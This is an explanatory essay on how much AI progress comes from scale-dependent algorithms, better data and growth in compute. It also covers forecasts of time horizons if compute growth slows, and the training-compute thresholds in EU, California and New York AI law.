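The researchers began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component of a model and trained it again. They started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss. With an older activation function (part of the arithmetic inside each layer), the model needed 1.17 times as much compute. With an older way of encoding word order, it needed 1.44 times as much. Changing where the network rescales its internal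 numbers had the largest effect, at 1.87 times, and replacing the modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, raised the requirement 1.67 times. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made almost no difference.

These gains also overlap. If the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 multiplied, reversing all four would raise the compute needed to 3.55x. When the researchers reversed them together, the model needed only 1.33x as much. The combined gain since the networks that preceded the Transformer was 7.9x, against a predicted 21.7x. Adding generous figures from other studies for data, tokenizers (which split text into pieces) and "mixture of experts" designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) brings the total to about 76x, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

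One explanation is that the 2024 estimate is far too high, as Whitfill's criticism might suggest. Gundlach and colleagues looked into another explanation, that the important innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs.

They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading network design for language before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM, and tuned each design separately. At a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute. At a loss of about 4.4, which takes the Transformer roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needs 29 times as much. (Ho's essay gives 6.3x and 26x, from an earlier version of the paper.)

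The gap widens because the curves have different slopes. Both designs follow a scaling law in which the loss, minus its unavoidable part of about 1.9, falls as a power of compute. The exponent is −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss and about 14% of the LSTM's. A Transformer with the older components from the ablations has an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the modern components seem to reduce the compute needed by a similar factor at every scale.

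The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on the network. In 2022, a study of a model called Chinchilla found that network and data should grow about equally. With a hundred times more compute, Kaplan's rule makes the network 29 times as large and uses 3.5 times the data, while Chinchilla's rule increases each about tenfold. The gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule is small at the scales Kaplan tested but grows with larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, and they acknowledge it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's rule.

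They then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Source of gain, relative to an LSTM | Factor at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two innovations account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The 22,000x figure is 6.5 times as large, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference. Even if they explained all of it, the two innovations would still account for about 72% of the 22,000x.

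### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stop at around 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on a straight-line trend continuing for another five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP to check this, and nobody is likely to pay for it. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller than they measured. The gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x if the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17x to 2.16 million x if the curves may also shift within the measured range. The second range is probably too wide, because it allows losses that contradict the experiments, but even the first leaves the 3,360x estimate very uncertain.

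In the earlier version of the paper, extrapolating to about 10^23 FLOP gave a figure of more than 20,000x, very close to the 2024 estimate of 22,000x. The agreement is weaker in the current version, and it was never strong evidence because the 2024 estimate is itself disputed.

The slopes could be off by 25%. The statistical error of the fit is tiny, but researchers have spent years learning to train Transformers well at different sizes and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also don't cover reasoning, post-training or anything invented since 2023.

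The qualitative result is much more reliable. The gap grows within the range the researchers measured, without any extrapolation, and the two scale-dependent innovations make up most of the gain in every variant they tried. Their share may even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but both studies suggest that mixture-of-experts also belongs in the scale-dependent group.

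This also makes the yearly rate depend partly on the baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year and never change the algorithm. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer if their advantage over it is a constant 2x. The 63% figure therefore doesn't imply that next year's models will be 63% more efficient than today's.

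### The case for data

Ho doubts that algorithms improved as fast as the estimates suggest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew 10x a year, its software should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks don't look that different. The researcher Beren Millidge explains such cases by arguing that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

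GPT-2's developers used text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use models to generate synthetic data for the tasks they care about. They also build practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error. As Ho notes in support of Millidge, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. Companies would be unlikely to pay this much if data made little difference.

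The strongest evidence concerns distillation and synthetic data. DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute and no new network design. Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic data, also did very well for their size. A few such gains combined could explain a lot of measured software progress.

But part of this saving is only apparent, because the 3% figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also can't explain all of the progress, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found gains of 6x a year.

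The direct way to compare the contributions of algorithms and data is to train old and new algorithms on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data was worth a 12.0x increase in compute, and the newest recipe 3.7x. These gains equal 1.51x a year for data and 1.24x for algorithms, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

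Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent in terms of test scores, but in terms of compute they overlap a great deal. When the researchers changed both, they measured a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives 44x. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern in their ablations, and it is a good reason to distrust any total calculated by multiplying separate improvements.

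The experiment supports Millidge, but only at small scale. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. Large models can absorb poor text along with the good, and they need so much text that a developer who filters strictly may run short and have to repeat it. Forethought cites a study claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the 12x would shrink at the frontier, while scale-dependent algorithms would contribute more. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a more varied dataset with scientific papers and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based text, probably because neither papers nor code help on these tests.

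Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, expert-written data or practice environments, where developers now spend their money. Ho observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent innovations can. He concludes that both explanations matter, but he can't make the numbers fit either one.

New algorithms that work equally well at every scale seem to account for surprisingly little progress. Patel and Han put it at 24% a year. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates a total gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. The 2.6x gain in Gundlach and colleagues' table for 2017 to 2023 works out to about 17% a year. These estimates aren't independent, since Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, and none of them can account for what developers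 keep secret. Reasoning is the clearest omission. Ho cites an estimate that the gains from early reasoning models on some benchmarks were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models also cost much more to run.

### What each answer would change

If scale-dependent innovations dominate, software progress slows when compute does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model:

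capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If a developer stops increasing training compute, capability rises until A reaches T and then stays at T², even if the algorithms keep improving. Nobody claims that AI works exactly like this, but the model shows how someone could measure rapid software progress for years and then see it end soon after compute stops growing.

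Forethought made a less extreme calculation, based on the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, a gain of about 7x over three years instead of 35x. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the Transformer. Forethought cautions, however, that if each new scale makes different innovations worthwhile, the past rate could be too high or too low as a forecast, and researchers working at a scale nobody has reached yet might find more than expected.

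Scale-dependent gains also go mainly to the developers with the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they studied may be worth only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360x for a large run in 2023. They put the gain from cheaper hardware over ten years at 32x, so a university group with a small budget would have benefited more from better chips than from a decade of algorithmic advances.

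Gains from data are more like gains from spending, because a rich company can buy expert examples and practice environments, and a rival can hire the same suppliers. Others can get some of the benefit without paying, by downloading public datasets or training on a leading model's outputs. A cap on the size of training runs would leave most of these gains intact, apart from the effects of scale on filtering. But the gains from cleaning up existing text must run out, because the supply of text is limited. Patel and Han say their experiment leaves open whether synthetic data can take over.

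Algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale would continue through a pause in compute growth, at least while researchers had enough compute for experiments, and would help everyone who learned of them. People who put 3x a year into a forecast usually have this kind of gain in mind. If such gains really were that fast, three years without growth in training compute would still bring a gain of 27x, and a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match today's leader in about four years. At 30% a year, the three-year gain would be 2.2x, and the smaller developer would need almost 18 years to catch up to that level, unless it got better data or copied the leader's model.

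## Forecasting AI progress if the growth of computing power slows

Developers use computing power both to train models and to find better software, so a slowdown in its growth could hold back AI progress in two ways. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a small model of this effect, in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth slows from 4x to 2x a year, which halves the rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon's growth rate also halves. With OpenAI's own spending plans as the input, one milestone arrives seven years later in the model than a simple trend line suggests.

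### From compute to the time horizon

Y is METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. A is the software multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. The horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

Software improves according to an equation that economists use for research in general:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

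The constants β and λ are both positive. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of software is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As software gets better, A^β rises, and the same experiment compute brings a smaller percentage gain. This is how the model represents ideas getting harder to find. Software can keep improving at a steady rate only if E grows fast enough to make up for it, and then

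growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where growth means the yearly rate on a logarithmic scale. Compute is currently growing so fast that, by the researchers' estimate, any gap between the actual rate and this steady one halves within months.

The growth of the time horizon follows from the first equation:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and software stays the same. If a developer splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed shares, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, so

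growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The two growth rates are proportional only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer from historical trends that it is. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Given the equations, both trends could hold only if γ stayed the same.

Any two steady trends have a constant ratio, though, whether or not one causes the other. So the researchers also estimated γ within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, much as Ho and colleagues did with the Llama families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model's training data matched its size. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. But the largest models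 fell a little below the line, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported by the news site *The Information*. They assumed that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that FLOP per dollar keeps rising as it did from 2018 to 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly.

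| Milestone | Success rate | Returns to training compute | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One-week tasks | 50% | Diminishing | 7 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | Constant | 7 years |

Delays are longer for more distant milestones. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due five years later would arrive five years late. A model can complete longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so milestones that require 80% reliability are further away and more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. On OpenAI's figures, growth slows by more than half, since a milestone due in 2029 would arrive four years late.

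The delay also depends heavily on γ. Whitfill and colleagues use constant returns as their main case and note that, if returns diminish, their main results are a lower bound on the delay. The curve with diminishing returns fits their data slightly better and more than triples the delay for one-week tasks, but data from two families of models are not enough to determine which curve is right.

### If research labour matters too

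The result depends on the assumption that computing power for experiments, rather than research labour, limits software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more chips.

In an appendix they add human researchers to the equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the assumption seems harmless as long as the researchers are human. It matters much more if AI does the research. Suppose compute stopped growing altogether. In the main model, the growth of the horizon would fall toward zero. With the appendix's formula and human staff it would settle at about 15% a year, but if AI made the effective research workforce grow 10x a year, the horizon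 would almost double every year. (This formula lets extra researchers partly make up for missing compute, which is disputed.)

### What could slow compute, and when

OpenAI's forecast implies that capital will start to limit its growth around 2028. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research expects a slowdown by about 2029 because of limited investment or chip production. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the financial limit slightly later, on the grounds that growth at the same rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

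Chip-making capacity could run short at about the same time. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of the capacity of the world's chip factories. AI chip production could therefore double fewer than three times before it used nearly all of that capacity. If it doubled every year, this would happen around the start of 2028, and further growth would depend on new factories. The estimate does not cover the fast memory that AI chips also need in large amounts, which comes from factories that are just as slow to build.

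Electricity will probably become a constraint later. Another forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, expected the recent trend in training compute to hold until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company would be ready. To get from there to the 10 gigawatts that Bengio and colleagues consider feasible for 2030, power would have to grow about 1.8x a year, and compute could grow faster than that only if chips did more with the same power. Construction time is a related constraint, and Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that increasing lead times will slow growth.

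Data could become a limit sooner than any of these. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that developers could give reasoning training (practice on problems whose answers a program can check) about 30 times the compute that OpenAI's o3 model had received, but did not have enough useful practice environments. It expected them to quickly build more, but human labour would become the bottleneck if people have to make the environments largely by hand.

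The best recent evidence on whether progress will soon slow is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reports no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the following 12 months. METR is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also covers only one company and does not rule out a slowdown in 2028.

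### Faster progress after 2024

The model's claim about proportional growth can be tested now, unlike its forecast for the 2030s. The table shows that the time horizon has grown faster since 2024. The 2025 figures in the second and third rows come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last two rows use METR's revised test of early 2026, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones.

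| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3x |
| 2024 | Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9x |
| January–August 2025 | Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5x |
| 2024–2025, revised test | *METR time horizons now 10x year* | about 4 months | 8x |
| 2025 only, revised test | *METR time horizons now 10x year* | about 3 months | 16x |

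Some of this could be noise. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test could hardly put an upper limit on its abilities. METR's researchers agree that measurement is getting harder (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

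But other measures also suggest that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models get only five attempts to solve, showed no acceleration. The acceleration may therefore be limited to programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

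If horizon growth had kept its old ratio to compute growth, compute would have had to grow roughly 10x a year for the horizon to grow 10x a year. Training compute grew far more slowly. By May 2025, two years after GPT-4, Redwood Research could name only two models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, that had clearly used much more pretraining compute than GPT-4, and OpenAI was about to withdraw GPT-4.5. In August, Greenblatt counted several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, but saw no very large jump in ability from them.

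Whitfill and colleagues can reply that their model depends on total research compute, of which final training runs use only about a tenth. A developer whose final runs stay the same size can still make progress by using more compute for experiments. This helps explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up. With their estimates of γ (0.45) and λ/β (0.95), horizons would grow only about 1.8x a year if training compute stayed flat and experiment compute grew 4x a year.

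So either software improved much faster than before or γ rose. If γ stayed at 0.45 and training compute grew 4x a year, a horizon growing 10x a year would require software progress of about 40x a year. The same method gives an average of 3.5x a year since 2019. 40x is within the very wide range that Ho considers possible, but it looks more like a sign of a change that the model doesn't represent.

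Reasoning training is the obvious candidate to explain the recent faster progress. It initially used a small share of training compute, so developers could multiply that amount without making the whole training run much larger. OpenAI said that it used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. This explanation also fits Epoch AI's finding that two separate straight lines best describe the data, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. The effect of better data is harder to separate from that of reasoning training, because the practice environments are themselves data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written on the economics of AI, attributes most of the recent gains to inference compute instead.

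If the speed-up came from reasoning training growing from a small share of compute, it should end once that share is large. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It calculated that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted a gain of less than one year.

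Anthropic's progress showed no slowdown by October 2026. METR found that the scores of the company's models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth of training compute was not the cause, although the company was using more compute than before. This counts against Todd's earlier suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Claude Mythos's strong results might come from an unsustainably large increase in training compute. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up now comes from the use of AI in research. If that is right, the assumption that labour doesn't matter is already failing.

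The evidence of acceleration has limits. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and thezvi, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the trend. He reports that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

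The faster trend also changes what a slowdown in 2028 would delay. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.5 months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. Models might then reach that milestone before compute slows or soon after, which would remove most of the four-year delay. A slowdown could still delay progress to longer tasks and higher success rates.

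### Trend lines and models of causes

Given this record, a forecaster might prefer to ignore the causes and extrapolate the trend. Redwood Research observes that METR's trend stayed surprisingly smooth even as the source of the gains shifted toward reasoning training, and suggests that new approaches average out over time. If so, including the causes in a model mainly adds sources of error, as Cotra's software term did.

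Forecasting results give this view some support. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. The median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was worst on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%, partly because some of them judged by how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend. But extending trends worked badly for predicting AI companies' revenue, which many respondents assumed would grow 2–3x and which grew about 4.8x.

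Epoch AI's study of acceleration fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On the three measures that accelerated, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted better than a single straight line. This supports extrapolation, but nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before they existed, and deciding which models belong on it takes some knowledge of how developers train them. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and their forecasts can differ enormously a few years ahead.

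The two methods are more alike than they sound. Whitfill and colleagues forecast by multiplying the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth by future compute growth, which amounts to extending a trend line with compute in place of time. Chip forecasters face the same choice between Moore's Law, which ties progress to the calendar, and Wright's Law, which ties falling costs to the total number of units ever produced. The two laws give the same forecast while production grows exponentially, so data from years of steady growth can't show which is right.

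For AI, the plain trend line and the compute model give different forecasts once compute growth changes. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, and the horizon had been doubling every seven months, the trend line predicts a horizon 1.8 times as long as the compute model does after one year and 3.3 times as long after two. With a single measurement as uncertain as that of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval spans a factor of 13, it would take more than four years to distinguish the forecasts reliably. Averaging over many AI models would shorten the wait. But Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does. An unchanged trend in 2029 would therefore not refute the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, which leaves out this lag.

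The clearest test would be to track a developer whose total research compute grows at half its former rate for several years. If its models' time horizon on new, harder tasks kept growing as fast as before, the trend line would have been the better forecast, while growth that fell by about half would favour the compute model. Researchers could compare developers before 2028 if some developers' compute is already growing much faster than others', though they would have to allow for the slower ones copying the leaders' methods. Either comparison needs yearly figures for both experiment and training compute, which developers rarely publish.

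## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The European Union, California and New York have each set a training-compute threshold in law. Developers whose models exceed it have safety duties that most other developers do not. The laws use compute as a proxy for what models can do, but because of software progress, the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year.

### The thresholds in force

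Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this amount, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

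The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Under SB 53, passed in 2025, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and release a transparency report for each model. Developers that meet only the compute threshold need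 only publish a high-level report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it now has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, used spending on training compute instead of revenue. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

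The laws also differ in which compute they count. California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error practice used to train reasoning) or other material change. The preamble to the EU's Act also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, which California's definition does not. The same model can therefore have a higher total under the EU's law than under California's. Lawfare lists how to apply California's definition among the ambiguities that state officials should resolve.

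### Why legislators chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the most suitable single measure for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. It correlates with capability, and so with risk, though imperfectly. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, outsiders can verify it, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares companies with small budgets.

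A developer can estimate training compute in advance, because training an ordinary Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. An inspector could check an estimate against the hardware used. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 7 × 10^25 operations. Reasoning training makes the advance estimate less reliable, because the model produces many attempts at each problem and the developer may continue for as long as the results improve.

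Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter. They recommend that a model above the threshold trigger notification, followed by tests and a risk assessment, and that the results, rather than compute alone, determine which safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

If crossing the threshold only requires a developer to submit a form and run some tests, the threshold should be low, because including a harmless model adds little burden, while missing a dangerous one lets it escape scrutiny. The more a law demands of developers above the threshold, the stronger the argument for a high one. Much of the 2026 dispute over the 10^25 threshold is about how heavy the duties should be.

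### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

As training compute grows, more models pass a fixed threshold, including models far behind the frontier. A developer whose largest run takes 10^24 FLOP would pass 10^25 in about 17 months and 10^26 in just under three years if its training compute grew 5x a year, as the frontier's has. Even on a constant budget, it would pass 10^25 in about six years if chip price-performance improved at the 49% a year that Epoch AI estimates. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26.

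The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls this potential "scope creep" and gives it as the reason SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions. But a model far behind the frontier can still be dangerous. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will benefit from five more years of software progress than GPT-4, one of the first models of that size, and should be considerably more capable. If legislators were right to worry about models of that size in 2023, they have more reason to worry in 2028. Covering the extra models is a mistake only if the law is meant for the frontier alone, or if experience has shown that GPT-4's abilities were not dangerous enough to justify the duties. The second reason has some force, since society has lived with models at GPT-4's level for years without a catastrophe.

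Software progress causes the opposite failure, by allowing dangerous models to fall below the threshold. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP when a law passes, then after t years it takes

training compute needed = 10^26 ÷ (yearly software progress)^t

If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by 3x a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with about 10^25 FLOP after two years. At 10x a year, which is Ho's central estimate, it would take 10^24. Cheaper chips would let more developers pay for the training, though they don't change the FLOP required. If price-performance continues to grow 49% a year, matching a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $25 million after two years at the slower rate of software progress and a little over $2 million at the faster one.

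A small developer may progress more slowly than these figures imply, because scale-dependent innovations help it less, or more quickly, because distillation lets it catch up faster.

It is hard for a legislature to correct both failures, because one requires a higher threshold and the other a lower one. The table starts from 10^26 and assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 5x a year.

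| Years after the law passes | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs | Threshold that follows a fixed capability, with software progress of 3x a year | The same, at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After two years, the two kinds of threshold differ by a factor of 225 at the slower rate and 2,500 at the faster one. If the law is mainly meant to guard against the newest models doing something nobody has seen before, regulators should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If it is mainly meant to keep a known ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, from becoming widely available, they should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve.

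Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology has to recommend how to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest training runs grow, this points to a higher compute threshold. The legislators knew that a higher threshold could miss dangerous models. One of the bill's findings, as published in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk. The legislators said that additional legislation may be needed at that time.

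### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold for the United States in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The company added that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

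A draft federal bill became public in October after Politico obtained it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine developers and their frontier models. The department could ask a federal judge to stop the release of a model that threatened at least $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to 50 or more people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The draft would demand more of developers than the reports California requires.

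David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was previously the White House's AI czar, objected to the threshold. In a post on 17 October that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, and that rich companies could bear those costs more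 easily.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, and that a company the size of Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But the size test in the published framework largely addresses this problem. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million could train a model of 10^26 FLOP and remain outside the rules. Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, calls it a translation of those ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the bill also includes the size test, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the near future. Sacks did write "eventually", and more start-ups will pass $500 million in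 revenue as the industry grows, but they will hardly be small developers by then.

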